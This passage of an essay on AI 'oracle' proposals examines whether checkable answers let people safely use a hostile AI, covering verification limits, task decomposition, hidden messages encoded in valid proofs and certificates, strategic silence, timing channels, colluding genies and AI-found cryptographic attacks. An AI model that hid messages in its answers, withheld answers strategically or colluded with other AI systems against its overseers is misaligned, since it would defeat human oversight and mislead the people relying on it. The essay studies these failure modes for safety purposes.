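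In the later essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth describes this disagreement as the main difference between his and Christiano's views of AI. If solutions are generally easy to check, people can delegate almost anything. Wentworth expects that many of the things he has bought for his house have flaws he would care about but has never noticed. For example, anyone can check that a chair holds their weight, but a shape that is bad for the back may take years to do harm.

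Another participant in these debates observed that choosing a refrigerator does not fit the theory of NP, because nobody has written down what makes one refrigerator better than another. If there were a simple formula for that, a buyer could score every model and choose the best. This explains much of the dispute between Christiano and Wentworth. Christiano's examples mostly concern properties that people can state, or can recognise when someone points them out, and a formal checker strengthens his case for these. It does not help with the properties that worry Wentworth, which nobody thinks to check.

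### Why AI is best at what people can check

The AI researcher Jason Wei made a related claim in July 2025. His "verifier's law", in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five properties that help:

- Everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
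- The result of the check closely matches the real quality of the solution.
- It is easy to rank solutions from worse to better.

These properties suit training in which a model tries many solutions and learns from each score. Wei predicted that within a few years AI would solve every solvable problem that had all five properties. As evidence, he noted that AI had solved most of the benchmarks people had proposed, and that nearly all popular ones had the first four properties. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a benchmark without those properties would be unlikely to become popular. Mathematics in 2026 provides better evidence. Proof checkers are fast and almost perfectly reliable, and AI systems have made great progress on problems that people could state formally.

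Wei also gives examples of answers that are harder to check than to produce. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. Preparation can sometimes make checking easier. A programming exercise becomes easy to check after someone has written thorough tests, just as the pupils' places became checkable once the council had voted.

If Wei is right, AI systems will be strongest on questions whose answers can be checked, so the oracle proposal will apply to a large and growing body of useful work. But people will be tempted to trust the same systems on questions where training has been less effective and nobody can check the answers.

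### Evidence from plans for AI safety

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research, a kind of work that has no certificate. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

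The researchers found the task hard. Before the discussions, one researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After discussion, the figure was 68% for judgements made with strong confidence. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would prefer the same proposal in 77% of these pairs.

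The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the others ranged down to about 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so only Fable 5 beat chance, and narrowly. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, it is hard to rank the models.

Some of the models' mistakes look correctable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, even though the instructions told them not to. Removing that question raised their accuracy by 17 points, though the test covered only 18 pairs.

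No checker can settle disagreements about what makes a research proposal valuable. In *TASTE*, such differences accounted for 21% of the disagreements between researchers. Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, accounted for 23%, and experiments might settle those. A reader of the paper objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, and with more time they might have agreed more often, since one of them had misread the proposal in 17% of the disagreements.

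The figures for the human judges matter more to the oracle proposal than the models' scores, because people would have to judge the oracle's plans. The judges in this study often disagreed about proposals from a model that was not trying to deceive them, whereas a hostile oracle would choose the plans that its readers were most likely to misjudge.

The situation is different when success can be measured with a number. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents benchmarks for ten known faults of AI models, such as deception. The agents proposed methods for reducing them, trained a small model with each method and kept what improved the scores. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements also held on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models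 up to 4.7 times larger.

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that people can delegate such tasks even to AI systems they do not trust, because anyone can measure the result. People still have to decide which numbers are worth improving. A benchmark for deception is a specification, and a model might score well on it and still deceive people in ways that it does not measure. frmsaul also considers it harder to find a number that shows whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

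Other research also suggests that AI systems do better once somebody has fixed the question. In *TasteVal* (2026), where the problem was fixed and the results could be scored, the best model beat the human experts. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. This resembles Bob's complaint that the hard part is thinking up the theorems.

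*IdeaTaste* (2026) provides evidence to the contrary. It compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on research published up to 2025, with human papers from 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. This measure favours ideas that people already liked, so a brilliant but unfashionable proposal would score badly. However, experts in a blind review gave the lowest marks to AI proposals that resembled no human paper, which suggests that most of these were weaker.

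### Splitting a question into parts

People may get more from a checkable oracle by dividing a large question into smaller ones. A city that wants protection from floods could ask for the cheapest barrier of a given strength, a verified program to control the pumps and a construction schedule with an optimality bound. A checker can certify each of these answers, or could do so once engineers agree on a specification. The city would then use its own judgement only for the remaining questions.

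In formal mathematics, a proof can be split into parts without losing any certainty. If an oracle proves a lemma and then proves that a theorem follows from it, the kernel checks both steps and that the lemma means the same thing in each, so nobody would have to judge whether the many modules of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis fit together.

Outside mathematics, a system can fail even when each part works as specified. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one program reported thruster force in pounds and another expected newtons, which made the figures wrong by a factor of about 4.4. Each program could have passed a check against its own specification. A formal rule for the data passed between them would have exposed the mistake, but only if someone had thought to include the units.

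If two departments in a hospital each ask for the shortest schedule, both can receive a valid certificate and still book the only anaesthetist for the same time. To avoid this, they have to state the shared limit and solve the two problems together, but the combined problem may have no short certificate of optimality.

When people must judge by eye whether the parts fit, small risks add up. If a plan has 20 such joins and people judge each one correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, they have about an 82% chance of getting all 20 right. A hostile oracle would lower that chance by putting a flaw where people are likely to miss it.

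If the oracle itself divides the question into parts, it can leave one out. The flood barrier may be strong, cheap and on time, but still send water into the next town because nobody asked where the water would go. A second AI system could search for missing questions, so that people would only have to judge the ones it raised. As in Leike's example of the bugs, judging them is easier than thinking of every question, but no checker can certify that the list is complete.

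## What a correct answer can still do: remaining choices and harmful truths

An oracle can do damage even with a true answer and a valid proof. Premise 4 excludes this by assuming that an accepted answer gives the oracle no useful influence and does no harm of its own. A hostile oracle gains influence when a question has many correct answers, because it can pick the one that suits its goals. The asker can remove that choice by making only one answer acceptable, but this does not help if the one correct answer is itself dangerous.

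### Choosing among correct answers

Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts its payroll, with a proof that the output is in order and contains exactly the same entries as the input. The oracle supplies a program that does this and also sends a copy of the payroll to an outside address. The proof is still valid because the specification covers only the sorted output and doesn't restrict network use.

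The company can add the condition that the program must not touch anything except the list, but many programs will still meet the longer specification. They differ in their methods, their variable names and the order of interchangeable steps, and the oracle can use any of these differences to send a message to a reader, an accomplice or another AI system. An oracle that can choose among 1,024 valid programs can convey 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024), enough for two letters of the alphabet. If a program has 200 places where either of two steps could come first, the oracle can convey 200 bits, enough for 40 letters.

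Certificates leave the oracle the same kind of freedom. In the bakery example, the oracle proved that no plan earns more than 11 by supplying the multipliers 2 for the oven, 0 for butter and 1 for yeast. Any butter multiplier v from 0 to ⅔ also works, as long as the oven multiplier is 2 − 3v and the yeast multiplier is 1 + 2v. By writing v to 300 decimal places, an oracle could hide almost 1,000 bits in a valid certificate. Formal proofs have room for even more hidden data. If a proof of 17 million lines contained one free choice between two options in every hundred lines, it could carry 170,000 bits, or about 21,000 characters of text.

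In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano worried that a correct answer could carry a harmful message. He imagined a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis containing an encoded threat that tricks its readers into giving the AI more influence. A program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI.

The checker can verify the evidence without showing it to anyone, as in Yudkowsky's one-bit oracle. But people who ask for a program or a design need to see the answer, so if several answers are correct, the oracle can still choose which one they see.

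### Leaving only one acceptable answer

The remedy is to accept only the canonical answer, the one a fixed rule selects. The bakery could insist on the smallest possible butter multiplier, which leaves only 2, 0 and 1. A rule that works for almost anything is to take the shortest valid answer and break ties alphabetically. The asker has to choose the rule and the language in advance, because the order depends on how the answers are written.

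An oracle asked for the canonical answer could return a different one and claim that it comes first. The asker can instead find the canonical answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, as with the one-bit oracle. The oracle justifies a "yes" by showing the checker an example. A "no" often has no short certificate, so a 2022 proposal has the oracle justify it with an interactive proof.

Suppose the certificates for some question are three bits long, and only 011, 101 and 110 are valid. The asker does not know this and wants the first valid one.

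| Question | Answer | Evidence for the checker | What the asker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a valid certificate start with 0? | Yes | The certificate 011 | It starts with 0 |
| Does one start with 00? | No | An interactive proof | It starts with 01 |
| Is 010 valid? | No | The checker tests it | It is 011 |

Without the interactive proof, the asker might treat silence as a "no", which would let the oracle steer the search. To lead the asker to 110, the oracle could stay silent when asked about certificates that start with 0, and again about those that start with 10. The asker would then try those that start with 11 and find 110. With the interactive proof, the oracle would have to prove that no valid certificate starts with 0, which is false. Apart from the protocol's small soundness error, it can only let the search reach 011 or stop it.

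A checker can try all eight three-bit strings, but not all of the roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings of 300 bits. Even at that length, the search needs only about one question per bit, plus a few to find the length. The asker can also combine the steps by demanding a certificate together with an interactive proof that no valid one comes before it. The checker then releases the certificate and discards the rest.

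As with other interactive proofs, the difficulty is the work this demands of an honest prover. The 2022 proposal leaves open how much extra work that would be, and says it might make the scheme useless or put a careful team too far behind its rivals. The method looks practical for short answers and for questions whose canonical answer is easy to recognise, such as a pair of factors in order of size, but hopeless for long formal proofs. When a commenter suggested asking for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis together with a proof that it was the shortest, Christiano replied that a hundred clever people might prove the hypothesis in a hundred years, but he very much doubted that they could also show they had found the shortest proof.

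A canonical answer may also be unsafe. Christiano noted that people would be in trouble if a typical solution to their problem were destructive, for instance if almost all cures for cancer also wiped out humanity. They could then receive a dangerous cure without the oracle having selected it, because nobody had selected a safe one.

### Silence and timing

Even when a question has only one acceptable answer, the oracle can decline to give it. This choice conveys up to one bit per question, which may be enough to influence what people do next. Suppose a government asks for a verified reactor design and a verified battery design, and the oracle can produce both but supplies only the reactor design. That design is correct and the only acceptable answer to its question, but by withholding the other, the oracle has pushed the country towards nuclear power.

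The 2022 proposal treats strategic silence as a potentially fatal obstacle and suggests two partial remedies. One is to replace or modify an AI that people suspect of withholding answers. They could give different AIs problems of different estimated difficulty and look for suspicious failures. This works only if people can judge in advance how hard a problem is. OpenAI, for example, published papers on only some of the mathematics problems it gave its model in 2026, and an outsider cannot tell a problem that the model could not solve from one that it decided not to solve.

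The other remedy is to commit in advance to a plan that states the next question after each possible reply. The oracle can still choose a path through the plan, but people can inspect every path before they switch the oracle on. Five questions with two possible outcomes each have at most 32 endings, which a committee could discuss one by one, but fifty questions have more than 10¹⁵, too many to inspect. A more basic drawback is that people who can write the whole plan must already know roughly how to reach their goal, whatever the oracle tells them, and for the most ambitious goals they may not.

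The oracle can also choose when to answer. If it can reply at any second within an hour, its choice of moment can convey almost 12 bits of information. To prevent this, the checker accepts evidence only within a fixed period, say ten minutes, and always reports the result when the period ends. A late answer counts as no answer. The sandbox must also block every other channel, such as the computer's electricity use.

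### Giving a hostile system a reason to answer

In 2010, Christiano tried to solve the problem of silence by penalising it. In his thought experiment, the hostile genie in the bottle wants to end human civilisation, but it wants even more for its owner to release it into its own world, from which it cannot affect ours, rather than destroy it. The owner can conjure as many genies as necessary and uses a new one for each question.

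1. The owner asks whether the genie can find a proof of a theorem that has a certain length or starts with certain digits.
2. The genie has ten minutes to give a proof to a filter, which checks it.
3. When the ten minutes are over, the filter reports "yes" or "no" and nothing else.
4. The owner releases the genie after a "yes" and destroys it after a "no".

The owner destroys the genie even if there was no proof to find. This harsh rule means nobody has to detect lies. One commenter asked why the owner could not threaten the genie and ask the question in plain English. Christiano answered that an owner can punish a lie only after recognising it. Here the genie cannot fake a "yes", because the filter requires a proof, and every "no" brings the same punishment. A genie that cares most about its own release will therefore supply a proof whenever it can.

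The questions lead to the first proof the genies can find, which may not be the first that exists. The scheme therefore demands far less than an interactive proof that no earlier proof exists, but its guarantee depends on what the genies want.

The simple version takes about two questions per bit. Christiano estimated that a cleverer one could extract a proof a trillion bits long with about 80 questions. A trillion is roughly 2⁴⁰, so about 40 questions are enough to find the length by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths. The owner then adds random conditions, each of which about half of all possible proofs satisfy. If the genies can find 1,024 proofs of the right length, about 512 of them meet one condition and about one meets ten conditions. About 40 more questions are enough to find how many conditions leave a single proof. The last genie has to hand over the whole proof but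 can't choose which one, because the conditions select it at random instead of taking the alphabetically first.

Christiano replaced the genie with an AI whose goal is for someone to press its reward button before its punishment button. He thought this would be much easier to build than a friendly AI, because people can at least write the goal down. A commenter objected that a self-improving AI would have to preserve even this goal every time it rewrote itself, which might be the hardest part of building a friendly AI. Christiano agreed that this was difficult but expected a simple goal to survive more easily than a complicated one.

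The most damaging objections were that the genies could cooperate. Suppose every genie gives a proof only if the proof contains a certain hidden message. The genies that could have supplied earlier proofs stay silent, the owner destroys them, and the search ends at a proof containing the message. The genies would not have to communicate, since each could predict what others in its position would do. One commenter imagined genies that want to make paperclips, staples, buckets and spoons. Their message would lead people to release an AI that makes some of each.

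Christiano replied that a genie that sacrifices itself gets the worst possible outcome, and later genies have nothing to offer that would make up for it. He admitted that the scheme would fail if a genie valued a share of the world more than its own release. To avoid this, he suggested goals such as producing the first paperclip as soon as possible. Another commenter thought real AIs were unlikely to have such convenient goals. An AI that took over the world might find a way to undo its punishment.

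Christiano argued that each genie does better by answering, whatever the others do. He later saw a flaw in this argument through Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice. A reliable predictor offers a player a closed box and an open box that contains $1,000. It has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the player to leave the open one. Whatever is in the closed box, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, yet the players who take only the closed box become rich. An AI might reason as those players do and keep to a policy that leaves it worse off in the case at hand. A later comment suggested that the genies might commit to cooperating before any of them knew whether it could find a proof, and so before they knew which of them would lose by it.

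Christiano added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all", and credited remarks by the commenters Wei Dai and cousin_it. His version fails worse than the one with interactive proofs, because genies that cooperate can choose which proof people see. With interactive proofs, they can only stop the search, since a false "no" would almost certainly fail the check. Neither version can force a hostile oracle to answer.

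### A new attack with a valid proof

An oracle's answer can be dangerous even when the oracle has no choice in what it returns. If an oracle must factor the number behind an RSA encryption key and return the smaller prime first, only one answer is correct, but that answer still breaks the key. The 2022 proposal lists breaking cryptographic systems and finding software vulnerabilities among the things such an oracle could clearly do.

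On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, a leading kind of post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that three of the papers support the security of lattice systems. The fourth describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. ML-KEM already protects about 70% of browser traffic to the internet company Cloudflare, usually in combination with an older method. Lean checked the proofs, and AI models compared the formal statements with the papers.

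Anthropic had shown the results to several cryptographers two weeks earlier. They belong to a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which published its view on the same day as the papers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack exploits the regular algebraic structure of certain lattices, which the standards use for efficiency. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on lattices without this structure.

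The attack would also take far too much computation to carry out. The panel estimates that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even against the smallest versions of the two standards. For comparison, the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Earlier attacks on the standards need much less computation, but are still far beyond practical reach.

The new attack matters because its number of steps grows more slowly as the lattice structure gets larger. In an invented example, where n measures the size of the structure, an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes 2 to the power 20 × (log₂ n)². When n is 256, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one takes far more, 2¹²⁸⁰. When n is 4,096, the old attack takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps and the new one takes fewer, 2²⁸⁸⁰. The real attack has a similar advantage for very large n. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and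 become more secure by using more components, so this advantage does not directly apply to them.

The panel expects researchers to improve the attack in the near future, and considers it an open question whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break older systems with far fewer resources. It also advises users to choose the highest security level they can support, to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and to design systems that let them quickly replace any one scheme.

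NIST (2026), the American agency that issues the standards, announced on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It urged organisations to speed up their transition, starting with high-risk systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) finds some reassurance in the attack, because AI companies are evidently examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA and "this is the best they found".

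### Why correctness does not settle whether to publish

Suppose the attack had needed only 2⁴⁰ operations, which a laptop could perform in minutes. Lean would have checked the proof by the same rules and accepted it. Publication would then have exposed a large share of the world's internet traffic. The theorem would state the number of operations, but neither it nor its proof would show who uses the system, how quickly they can replace it, or who wants to read their messages.

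These facts also change over time. Finding an attack on a system before anyone uses it does good, because it can prevent people from adopting the system. In an earlier project, Claude helped find an attack on HAWK, a candidate digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* notes that nobody had deployed HAWK and that neither result required changes to software in use.

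A different discovery became public only in part. On December 2, three American agencies said AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*), but one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to post-quantum methods at once. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice results. He declined to say which algorithms it affected (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

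Anyone can run the proofs of the lattice results and study the attack, but the public has to take the officials' word that the second discovery is valid, because the evidence for it might also help attackers. A sealed checker could reduce this conflict by confirming that a proof exists without revealing it. But just knowing that an attack exists helps attackers, because they then know it is worth looking for. Valsorda inferred from the wording of the official advice that the most common elliptic-curve systems, which use 256-bit keys, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. If he is right, the officials revealed roughly where the weakness is without describing it.

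### What a check on consequences would need

A separate check would have to take place before the answer becomes public, and it could begin before the oracle starts work. For a yes-or-no question, reviewers can consider what would follow from each answer and refuse the question if either would be too dangerous. A question such as "What is the fastest attack on this cipher?" has too many possible answers to consider in advance, so somebody has to see the result before deciding whether others may see it.

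Those reviewers need expert knowledge, enough time and the authority to hold the answer back. CIRG's early access to the lattice results resembles such a review, though the panel's published task was to assess the attack, not to decide on publication. Such reviews are also hard to keep quiet. In this case, rumours spread for two weeks before the papers came out, including false claims that someone had broken RSA.

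Reviewers also need a rule for weighing one group's safety against another's. The American government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether its agencies should disclose a security flaw or keep it secret for their own use. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the process does not weigh secrecy and safety evenly. Two honest reviewers with the same facts could disagree about the right balance, and no proof would settle their disagreement.

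In principle, people could write "publishing this answer will do no serious harm" as a formal specification and ask the oracle to prove it. This would need a mathematical model of attackers, companies and governments, and the proof would be only as reliable as that model. Until someone has such a model, reviewers have to rely on estimates, which a hostile oracle could try to influence if it chose the wording of the answer. A canonical answer protects the reviewers from this influence but does not make their decision easier.

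When the reviewers are unsure, they have a reason to wait, because they can release a withheld answer later but cannot withdraw a published one. Replacing a broken cipher does not fully repair the damage, because a new cipher cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded, and Valsorda quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt when they become able to. But waiting can also expose more messages. While officials keep the details of the second discovery secret, people who use the affected systems keep sending messages that an adversary may record and later read, and they have no official way of learning that their systems are at risk.
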